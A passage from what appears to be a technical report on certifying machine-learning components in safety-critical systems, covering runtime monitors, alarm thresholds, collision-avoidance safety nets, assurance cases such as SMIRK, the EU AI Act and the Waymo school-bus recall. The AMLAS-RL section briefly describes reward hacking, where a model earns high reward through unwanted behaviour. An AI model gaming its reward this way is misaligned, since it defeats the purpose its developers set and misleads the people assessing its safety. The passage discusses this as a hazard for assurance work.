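Monitors of operating conditions are the easiest to certify because they usually consist of written rules. Dario and colleagues' monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check, for example, that it is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and on a path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. The same rules were also useful for checking data before training. Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 images in a public training set complied with them. But the data included no weather records, so the monitor could not check for fog.

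The monitor's simple check for unfamiliar images measures each image's brightness, saturation, variety of detail and number of edges, and rejects the image if any value is extreme compared with the training set. If each measure independently rejects 1 per cent of ordinary images, the monitor will reject about 4 per cent of them.

An image's unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign that the network will get it wrong. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested how well monitors could tell when a widely used object detector had missed a person in everyday photographs. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people. Three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, set to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, raised this to only 65.1 to 65.5 per cent in the images they accepted.

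Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor did much better. They trained it on examples of the detector's misses, and it compares the detector's internal features with those of a second, more general network. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people and missed more than one in seven without a warning. The monitor lost most of its advantage on unfamiliar images, where a safety engineer would need it most. Across six kinds of these images, including sketches, tattoos and bad weather, the average fell to 34.2 per cent, against 32.8 per cent for the best standard method.

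Output monitors check for results that make no physical sense, such as an object that disappears for one frame. One could have raised an alarm in Tempe, where the system kept changing its label for the woman with the bicycle. A monitor would not help with the kneeling mechanic if the detector reported an empty road in every frame, because that output is consistent.

A network's confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the network is right. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), calibration often fails when conditions change. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier findings that calibration can worsen even where accuracy partly holds up, though larger models with more training data tend to do better on both.

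Engineers can recalibrate a detector by adjusting its scores to match its record on labelled images. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites an experiment on artificially fogged street scenes in which recalibration cut a measure of calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0. The detector still located objects less accurately in fog.

A detector that is well calibrated on average can also be poorly calibrated for a particular group. If one detected person in ten is kneeling, detections with a score of 0.9 could be correct 94 per cent of the time for people standing and 50 per cent for people kneeling, and the detector would still count as calibrated.

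### Trading missed hazards for false alarms

Every monitor needs a threshold, and lowering it catches more hazards but causes more false alarms. Suppose a fleet drives a million hours and has 10,000 encounters with people in its path, of which the detector misses 100. A monitor catches some of these misses but also stops cars needlessly. As in the earlier example of a miss rate, a miss leads to harm half the time in a driverless car and 1 time in 100 with an attentive driver. A needless stop leads to harm 1 time in 1,000, when someone drives into the back of the car.

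| Monitor's sensitivity | Misses not caught | Needless stops | Harmful events, driverless | Harmful events, attentive driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| Low | 40 | 100 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 6 | 1.1 |
| High | 1 | 20,000 | 20.5 | 20 |

Medium sensitivity is best for the driverless car, and low sensitivity is best for the attentive driver. With an attentive driver, the most sensitive monitor causes 20 times as much harm as no monitor. Uber made its software delay braking for a second because of the same concern about false alarms. The best driverless result, 6 harmful events per million hours, is 60 times the limit of one in 10 million hours, so this fleet needs a better monitor as well as a well-chosen threshold.

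Taylor and colleagues express the choice as a single number, λ, the number of false alarms one would accept to avoid one miss. If a detection has probability p of being a real object, ignoring it has an expected cost of λp and reacting to it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The car should therefore react when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

In the example, a miss by the driverless car is 500 times as harmful as a needless stop (λ = 500), so the car should react to anything with a probability p above about 0.2 per cent. With an attentive driver, λ is 10 and the threshold is about 9 per cent. The rule depends on p being accurate, which is hard to check for probabilities as low as 0.2 per cent.

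Their measurements show that keeping the miss rate low can produce many false alarms. The researchers allowed a standard detector to miss at most 20 per cent of objects. With one threshold for all kinds of bad weather, it missed 25.1 per cent in fog. On a second set of road images, using a threshold chosen on clear days led to misses of 28 to 36 per cent at night. Separate thresholds for each condition met the limit, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image in bad weather and 43 to 117 at night. The car would also have to detect the current condition, and the researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

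### Safety nets for collision avoidance

A monitor can avoid this trade-off if engineers know in advance exactly where the network is wrong. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues built such monitors, called "safety nets", for two simplified, open-source versions of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. HCAS advises pilots to turn, and VCAS advises them to climb or descend. HCAS consists of 40 small networks, one for each combination of eight values for the time to closest approach and five possible previous advisories. VCAS has nine, one for each possible previous advisory.

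Each system has a table with the right advice for every point on a grid of possible situations. The researchers ran the networks on every point and stored the correct advice wherever a network disagreed with the table. In flight, the software would round the current situation to the nearest grid point and use the stored correction for that point if there was one, and otherwise the network. The combined system therefore always agrees with the table at the grid points. Using a less accurate network would require more stored corrections but would not make the system less safe.

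| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Time per answer on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's objectives by construction. For LM-04, on generalisation, they replace a loose statistical bound with a gap of exactly zero, because they have tested every permitted input. This is a good argument for the grid points, but real aircraft also fly between them. HCAS has grid points every 9 degrees of bearing and, at ranges around 10,000 feet, every 2,000 feet. Rounding to the nearest point can therefore misplace another aircraft by up to 1,000 feet in range and nearly 800 feet sideways.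 The original systems interpolate between points instead of rounding. An earlier version of the method proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and a single time to closest approach.

The memory savings are also less impressive than they look. The researchers compare their results with the 4 GiB that a table for ACAS X would need, but HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations. HCAS, for example, fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. A plain list with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, which is less than the safety nets take, and would need no network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that tighter coding could reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB, but it could shrink the plain list too. Networks might save memory at full scale, where the grid for one part of the system that gives turning advice would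 have about 1.2 billion points instead of 53,792. The researchers caution that their sizes are not estimates for a certified product.

The method also needs a finite table of right answers, so it cannot protect a pedestrian detector.

### A robot arm inside a safety envelope

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a project with Hitachi in which a simulated robot arm moves a workpiece while a human worker enters its workspace. A component trained by trial and error plans the arm's path. The team went through a list of general AI risks, chose runtime safeguards against the relevant ones, and combined these safeguards into an "AI Safety Envelope" around the planner. The envelope follows the architectural measures in ISO/IEC TR 5469.

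In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each safeguard increased the share that ended safely, and using all of them together increased it more than any one alone. The envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely without it. Fraunhofer IKS calls the lost productivity acceptable, but its public account gives no rates, so outsiders cannot judge this. *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the project, concludes that the safeguards are effective. Even if all 10,000 scenarios had ended safely, the rule of three would support claiming a failure rate no lower than about one in 3,300.

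A robot arm is a favourable case for the pattern, because it can usually stop without creating a new danger.

### When stopping is not safe

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor and fallback can keep a vehicle safe, assuming that a safe action always exists and leads to a state in which another one exists. This assumption may not hold for an aircraft near touchdown. Dario and colleagues' runway detector is meant to work until the aircraft is 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 metres) from the runway, a distance that a light aircraft at 35 metres per second covers in about four seconds. If the monitor rejects the image then, the pilot may be able to climb away, but has little height or time to do so.

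The designers therefore have to bring the decision forward. They could require the monitor to confirm the guidance while the aircraft is still high enough to climb away easily, and rely on something else below that height, such as the pilot's own view or a radio-based landing system. A false alarm also becomes more dangerous during the approach. At 3 nautical miles out it means another circuit of the airfield, but just above the runway it could cause an accident.

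### When the monitor has to see the hazard

A monitor can easily check that a speed is below a limit. To check that the road is clear, it has to detect obstacles itself, which is the task that seemed to need a network in the first place. Bansal and colleagues use a conventional lidar method that detects only whether something is there, not what it is. Engineers can prove that it will find any obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies

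y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The method is then certain to detect a kneeling mechanic 0.9 metres tall from 70 metres away, but a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, only from 10 metres. Ignoring delays, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² can stop within those distances from 113 and 43 kilometres per hour respectively. The height of the smallest obstacle that matters therefore sets the highest speed with a guarantee.

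The guarantee also holds only if the sensors work and obstacles stand still or move away. It doesn't cover a pedestrian walking into the road, and Bansal and colleagues call crossing traffic an open problem. Their method therefore suits a stalled lorry on a motorway better than most of the situations the emergency brake is meant to handle.

### When both parts share a blind spot

A second copy of the detector misses the same people as the first, and a different design helps less if it was trained on the same images. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 person in 100. Both miss the same person 1 time in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but about 1 time in 200 if half of each detector's misses are kneeling people whom neither can recognise. A lidar with a conventional program is more likely to fail on different occasions than the camera detector, though heavy rain could affect both.

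A monitor can also develop a blind spot if it uses the learned component's outputs. Safety standards normally forbid this, but Bansal and colleagues argue for an exception. On its own, their lidar brake stops for anything ahead, including objects in the next lane, so they let it use the network's lane lines to decide which obstacles matter. They show that the brake loses its guarantee if it uses an output that also feeds the network's obstacle detection, but keeps it if lane detection and obstacle detection don't feed each other.

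That condition limits the guarantee more than it may seem to. In the main test, a single network produced both the lane lines and the obstacle detections, so the same input could cause errors in both. The network could miss a stalled car and also place it in the wrong lane, and the brake would then ignore it. This failure would not invalidate the proof, which covers only cases in which the lane lines are correct, but the proof does not show how often they are.

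Their formulas for the case where both functions fail show how a brake that uses the lane lines can raise the risk of a collision. Suppose a lane error causes a collision 10 per cent of the time, an undetected obstacle does so 50 per cent of the time, and a lane error makes such a brake miss the obstacle half the time. The probability of a collision is then 10 per cent with a separate brake, 32.5 per cent with a brake that uses the lane lines, and 55 per cent with no brake.

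### When the fallback is a person

A person acting as the fallback has to notice the alarm, believe it and act in time. At the medium setting in the earlier example, the monitor raises 90 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about 8 per cent are real. At the high setting, 0.5 per cent are real, and a person who has seen 200 false alarms for every real one will probably react slowly to the next alarm. Zimmermann and colleagues consider this alarm fatigue a key challenge for monitors that react to anything unusual.

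Rare alarms cause the opposite problem, because drivers get little practice in responding to them. At the medium setting, the monitor raises about one alarm per 900 hours, so someone who drives 500 hours a year would get one roughly every two years. Pilots can rehearse such events in a simulator, but most drivers never do. If an alarm comes 1.5 seconds before a collision, the driver may not have time to respond, so even a car with a driver needs an automatic fallback for those seconds.

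## From evidence to approval: assurance cases, certification and law

Proofs, tests, explanations and monitors each supply part of the evidence for a learned component, and somebody has to judge whether together they show that the product is acceptable. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that judgement. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ..." that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

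### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the detector misses at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres". Evidence is something an assessor can inspect, such as a test report with a miss rate of 3.2 per cent. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it must include the claims that the test images resemble the roads where the car will drive, that nobody trained the detector on those images, and that the car runs the same software that was tested. Each of these claims also needs evidence, so an assurance case grows into a tree of claims.

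AMLAS builds this tree in six stages, alongside the development of the component:

1. **Scoping.** The team describes the system and its surroundings, and decides which safety requirements fall to the learned component. For the emergency brake, the detector has to report a pedestrian early enough for the car to stop.
2. **Requirements.** The team turns this into statements that engineers can test, such as a maximum miss rate at a given distance.
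3. **Data.** It writes requirements for the data, then collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train the model and check it on the internal test data.
5. **Verification.** The team tests the model on data that had no influence on training, or proves properties of it.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers put the model into the complete system, test it in realistic scenarios and keep a log of its errors.

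Each stage of AMLAS adds a piece of the argument, and if one stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one. The middle stages involve much of the same work as EASA's learning assurance. AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, so it does not show how to derive an error rate for the component from the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle, which is the problem critics found in ISO/PAS 8800.

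### A published case: the SMIRK emergency brake

Companies rarely publish their assurance cases. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) released a complete one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the software and 185 gigabytes of images. It covers a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator.

SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car is on course to hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage", consisting of a second network and a few written rules, rejects detections that differ too much from the training data or are physically implausible, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If a detection passes, the car brakes fully.

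SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres per hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. A kneeling mechanic is therefore outside the requirements, and even a flawless assurance case for SMIRK would not be evidence that it detects people who kneel.

The top requirement is that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The hazard analysis identified two ways to violate it. Missing a pedestrian is likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for nothing can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The team set numerical limits for both, then tested the detector on about 209,000 new images:

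| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone fails the limit on false detections, so SMIRK needs the safety cage. Within 80 metres, the cage removed 307 false detections and also rejected 2,762 correct ones. Monitors usually involve this trade-off, and the miss rate stays within its limit even with the cage.

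The last row has two limits because the paper is inconsistent. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1 per cent of sequences, but the table of results uses 3 per cent. Borg and colleagues record the requirement as satisfied, although the complete component's 2.3 per cent is within only the 3 per cent limit. The discrepancy may be only a slip, but an assessor would have to resolve it before accepting the case.

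The limits are also open to question. The team took the figure of 93 per cent from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. They did not derive it from an acceptable rate of deaths.

For the system tests, the team reduced 2,430 combinations of speed, distance, angle and clothing to 25 scenarios that cover every pair of values. SMIRK started braking in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. Both count as passes because the test only required SMIRK to brake. In one of them, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. Assuming the pedestrian ran at 3 m/s, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have slowed the car to about 6 m/s by the time of impact. Borg and colleagues note that SMIRK barely reduced the speed but do not explain why.

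The tests for needless braking are weaker still. SMIRK had to ignore spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, whereas real roads have dogs, litter bins and cardboard figures. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that simulated data particularly limits the validity of such negative examples. They conclude that they have enough evidence of safety within the ODD. They also conclude that even this very restricted ODD led to a large safety case, with 34 items of documentation and data. None of these items explains how the network recognises a person. The team gave interpretability medium priority, and SMIRK's models provide no explanations with their outputs.

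### When the component learns by trial and error

AMLAS assumes that developers train a model on a fixed set of labelled data. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives a reward or penalty, and adjusts its behaviour, so the data it learns from depend on its actions. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method as AMLAS-RL. Its data stage produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of three data sets. An independent team writes the verification plan to find out where the model fails, and developers do not see it.

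The method also has to deal with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse. A high reward is therefore poor evidence of safety. The error log also has to record sequences of actions, because a single action may look harmless.

In their example, a simulated vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It reached the goal in 60.2 per cent of 1,000 internal tests, so the developers passed it to the verification team, which started it close to an obstacle in 250 trials. It reached the goal in 57.6 per cent of these and spent an average of 23.5 steps in unsafe zones, so Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to the data stage.

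The example shows the value of an independent team, but the standard of proof is low. With 1,000 trials, chance could shift the result by about 3 percentage points, so 60.2 per cent does not establish that the true rate is above 60 per cent. The general tests also compared the average time in unsafe zones with a limit that applies to every mission, and the average could be 15.5 steps even if many missions spent 30 steps there.

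### Arguing for safety or following a process

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 mostly prescribe activities. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, instead requires the developer to present a safety case that covers a long list of topics and known pitfalls, and an independent assessor checks it. The standard leaves the choice of methods largely open and sets no pass mark for performance on the road. ISO/PAS 8800 both prescribes activities and requires an assurance argument.

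A safety argument suits learned components because many of the activities that process standards prescribe, such as measuring code coverage, provide little evidence about them. A team using UL 4600 can substitute whatever evidence is relevant, but it has to defend the choice. But a process standard is easier to audit and leaves less room for a persuasive writer to make weak evidence look strong.

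In the best-known objection to safety cases, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. The standard example is the British Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people responsible for it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Leveson proposes that engineers instead look for ways the system could be dangerous.

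Defenders of safety cases reply that a good case does this too. The team writes down "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and has to answer each one. For SMIRK, a defeater might be that no verification image shows a person kneeling. Independent assessors can add their own. Bias also affects process standards, because a team can complete every activity on a list without looking hard for problems.

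SMIRK gives some support to both sides. Its developers recorded a requirement as met even though the result missed the written limit, the kind of error Leveson warns about. Outsiders can find the error only because the case sets out the requirement, the limit and the result. The reply to Leveson therefore depends on someone outside the team having the time and motivation to read the case critically, and most cases are confidential.

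### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A regulator can make a voluntary standard the easiest way to comply with the law. Aviation authorities accept DO-178C as one means of showing that airborne software is safe. An applicant may propose another means, but then has to persuade the authority that it is as good. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of standards it recognises, and a manufacturer can declare conformity to them instead of submitting some of the underlying evidence.

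The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a harmonised standard in support of an EU law, and then cites it in the Official Journal. A product that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer therefore does not have to prove compliance from scratch, though an authority can still show that the product is unsafe. ISO/PAS 8800 is not a harmonised standard, so conforming to it does not create this presumption.

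The AI Act's harmonised standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still under development.

### The AI Act after the July 2026 amendment

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026, partly because the standards were missing, and took effect on 27 July.

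Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The amendment redefined "safety component" as a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or other non-safety purposes do not qualify, unless their failure would be dangerous.

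A pedestrian detector for an emergency brake fits the definition by its purpose. A learned cruise control that follows too closely is a less clear case. Its maker could describe it as a convenience, and whether it meets the second half of the definition would then depend on whether a functional insufficiency counts as a failure or malfunction. Under ISO 26262, it does not. A court might well read the words more broadly, but the amendment does not settle the question.

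A high-risk component does not necessarily have to meet the Act's requirements directly. Annex I of the Act divides product laws into two sections. Section A products, such as medical devices and lifts, come under the Act itself. For Section B products, which include cars and aircraft, only a few articles of the Act apply, and regulators carry its requirements over into each sector's own rules. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B:

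| Example | Main law | What the AI Act does | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing aid | EU aviation regulation | Rule-makers have to take its high-risk requirements into account | Duty applies since 27 July 2026 |
| Pedestrian brake | EU vehicle approval rules | The same, for new vehicle rules | Duty applies since 27 July 2026 |
| Learned safety component in a factory robot | Machinery Regulation | The Commission has to add matching requirements to the machinery rules | To apply by 2 August 2028 |
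| Chest X-ray network in a medical device | Medical device law and the AI Act | Its requirements apply directly | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as certain biometric systems, have an earlier date of 2 December 2027. Both dates are postponements, and the original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026.

Article 108 links the Act to aviation by amending the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission takes the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules under that regulation. In July, the European Union added the same instruction to further articles, calling this a technical correction. Existing aviation authorities and procedures stay in charge, which is why EASA is writing its own rules in NPA 2025-07. "Taken into account" is weak wording that leaves EASA considerable freedom in how it adapts a requirement such as interpretable output for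 a cockpit.

For machinery, the European Commission has to ensure protection consistent with the AI Act. Until machinery has its own harmonised AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the harmonised standards for the AI Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP, explains that manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

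Of the products in the table, therefore, only the medical device must meet the Act's articles on interpretable output and human oversight as written. Even for that device, the Commission may limit some obligations if medical device law already provides equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify such cases.

### UN driving rules and US medical devices

Under UN vehicle rules, used in Europe, Japan and elsewhere, a government authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. UN Regulation No. 157 has covered automated lane keeping since 2021. It requires, for example, that the system avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 kilometres per hour. The manufacturer must also explain the system's functions and safety concept to the authority, and the vehicle must record when the system was active.

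In January 2026, the UN's expert group on automated vehicles approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving in general and passed it on for adoption. The draft requires a safety management system, a safety case, track and road tests, and monitoring in service. Automated driving should be at least as safe as driving by a competent and careful human. This approach is close to that of UL 4600, except that a public authority reviews the safety case.

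Neither regulation requires an interpretable model. Manufacturers must explain the architecture and the safety concept, but not what a trained network has learned. An authority can ask why a manufacturer believes its detector finds pedestrians, and the manufacturer can answer with test results.

US medical-device practice does not require interpretability either. Most AI devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows that they are as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. The FDA's guidance also encourages manufacturers to describe the model, its data, its limits and its performance for different groups of patients, but a manufacturer can do all of this for an opaque network.

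US law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can check the basis for its advice and need not rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption, so the pneumonia network would need clearance however well its outputs could be explained. The law therefore gives developers a reason to make simple advisory tools explainable, but no such incentive for perception tasks, where networks are hardest to explain.

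### Changing a model after approval

Freezing an approved model keeps the evidence valid, but it also keeps the model's mistakes, and a retrained model needs new evidence.

One answer is to agree on changes in advance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a medical device manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

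For the pneumonia network, a plan might allow retraining with X-rays from additional hospitals. The new version would have to detect at least 90 per cent of cases at every hospital, including two that supplied no training data, and could not fall more than 1 percentage point below the old version at any of them. If it failed, the manufacturer would keep the old version. The plan would not cover a new use, such as detecting tumours. If the plan required tests only at the original hospitals, a network that relied even more on the hospital clue would pass.

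The AI Act has a similar rule. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment. For cars under UN rules, Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have an approved system for managing software updates and to check whether an update affects the vehicle's type approval.

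The Act's transition rules could discourage manufacturers from improving existing products. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk model before the new rules apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that discovers a weakness in an older network may therefore face a full assessment only if it retrains the network, though other product-safety laws still apply.

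### Waymo and the school buses

The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects afterwards. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car drove round a stopped school bus and past its stop arm, near children who were getting off. US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and the agency considered it likely that similar incidents had happened before.

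Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. This suggests that the cars had usually detected the bus and that the error was in the decision to proceed. The public record does not show whether a learned component made that decision.

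The recall, which the NTSB says covered 3,067 vehicles, consisted of a software update that every affected car had already received. More incidents followed. The NTSB is investigating one that occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026 and others like it, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said it had completed the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) gives the completion date as 17 November 2025. It also notes that the agency has made no finding and that the public version of its notice hides the total number of incidents. Waymo says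 it has had no citations since March.

These facts show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but they do not show that it was useless. Suppose the cars encountered three times as many stopped buses after the update as before it, because the fleet drove more and the period was longer. If the update had halved the rate of violations, 60 per cent of the violations would still have happened after it. A regulator needs the number of encounters as well as violations, and neither is public.

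Waymo's record since March is also hard to interpret, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer and most American schools close for the summer. By the rule of three, showing that the cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 10,000 would take 30,000 encounters without a violation. Waymo's cars record every trip, so the company could collect these encounters from its logs if it had a reliable way to find the stopped buses. The detector the cars use while driving would be a poor choice, because it would leave out any buses it had missed.

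It is possible to verify a correction to driving behaviour, at least to a stated rate, but a year after this correction, nobody outside the company and the regulator can do so. Waymo's strong overall crash record does not show whether the correction worked either. An assurance case based only on having fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have missed this hazard, because a car can pass a school bus many times without hitting a child.

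### Who can check, and what they can see

The right to inspect a model and its data varies with the product:

| Who checks | When | What they can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body, an organisation that assesses products such as medical devices under EU law | Before sale, with later audits | Documentation and data sets, and the trained model if other means have failed |
| EU market surveillance authority, for products directly under the AI Act | Mainly after sale | Documentation and data sets, and source code if tests are not enough |
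| Vehicle approval authority under UN rules | Before sale and in service | The manufacturer's safety documentation, audits and its own tests |
| NHTSA | After sale | Incident records and answers to its formal requests |
| Private certification company | Whenever the manufacturer hires it | Whatever the contract allows |

Under the AI Act, a notified body can therefore get the network's parameters only as a last resort. Without them, it could run its own tests but could not attempt most proofs or look inside the network. Leaving the parameters until last makes sense if outside tests reveal most problems, but less so if they might miss a shortcut such as the hospital clue.

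Notified bodies may lack expertise more than they lack access. The July amendment introduced codes that specify which kinds of AI a notified body is competent to assess, including separate codes for images, text and generative AI. A body would need the codes for both medical devices and image processing to assess the X-ray network. Bodies that already work under the Section A product laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act, about six months before the rules for such products apply.

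Concern about liability also limits what outsiders learn. Borg and colleagues found that companies in the SMIRK project were highly reluctant to attach their names to anything that might imply responsibility, even though the project's braking system exists only in a simulator. The team therefore had to remove most of the information about who contributed what.

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. A manufacturer that wants a certificate against ISO/PAS 8800 hires a certification company. A process certificate attests that the manufacturer's procedures for developing AI meet the document's requirements, and it can be valid before the manufacturer has trained any networks. A product certificate attests that the assessor examined a particular component and found the required analyses, tests and argument.

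Neither certificate guarantees a particular miss rate, because ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the acceptance criteria to each project. Neither is a legal approval to sell a car. A car maker that buys a certified pedestrian detector should still ask which version the assessor examined, in what operational design domain (ODD), who chose the acceptable miss rate, and whether the requirements cover kneeling people.
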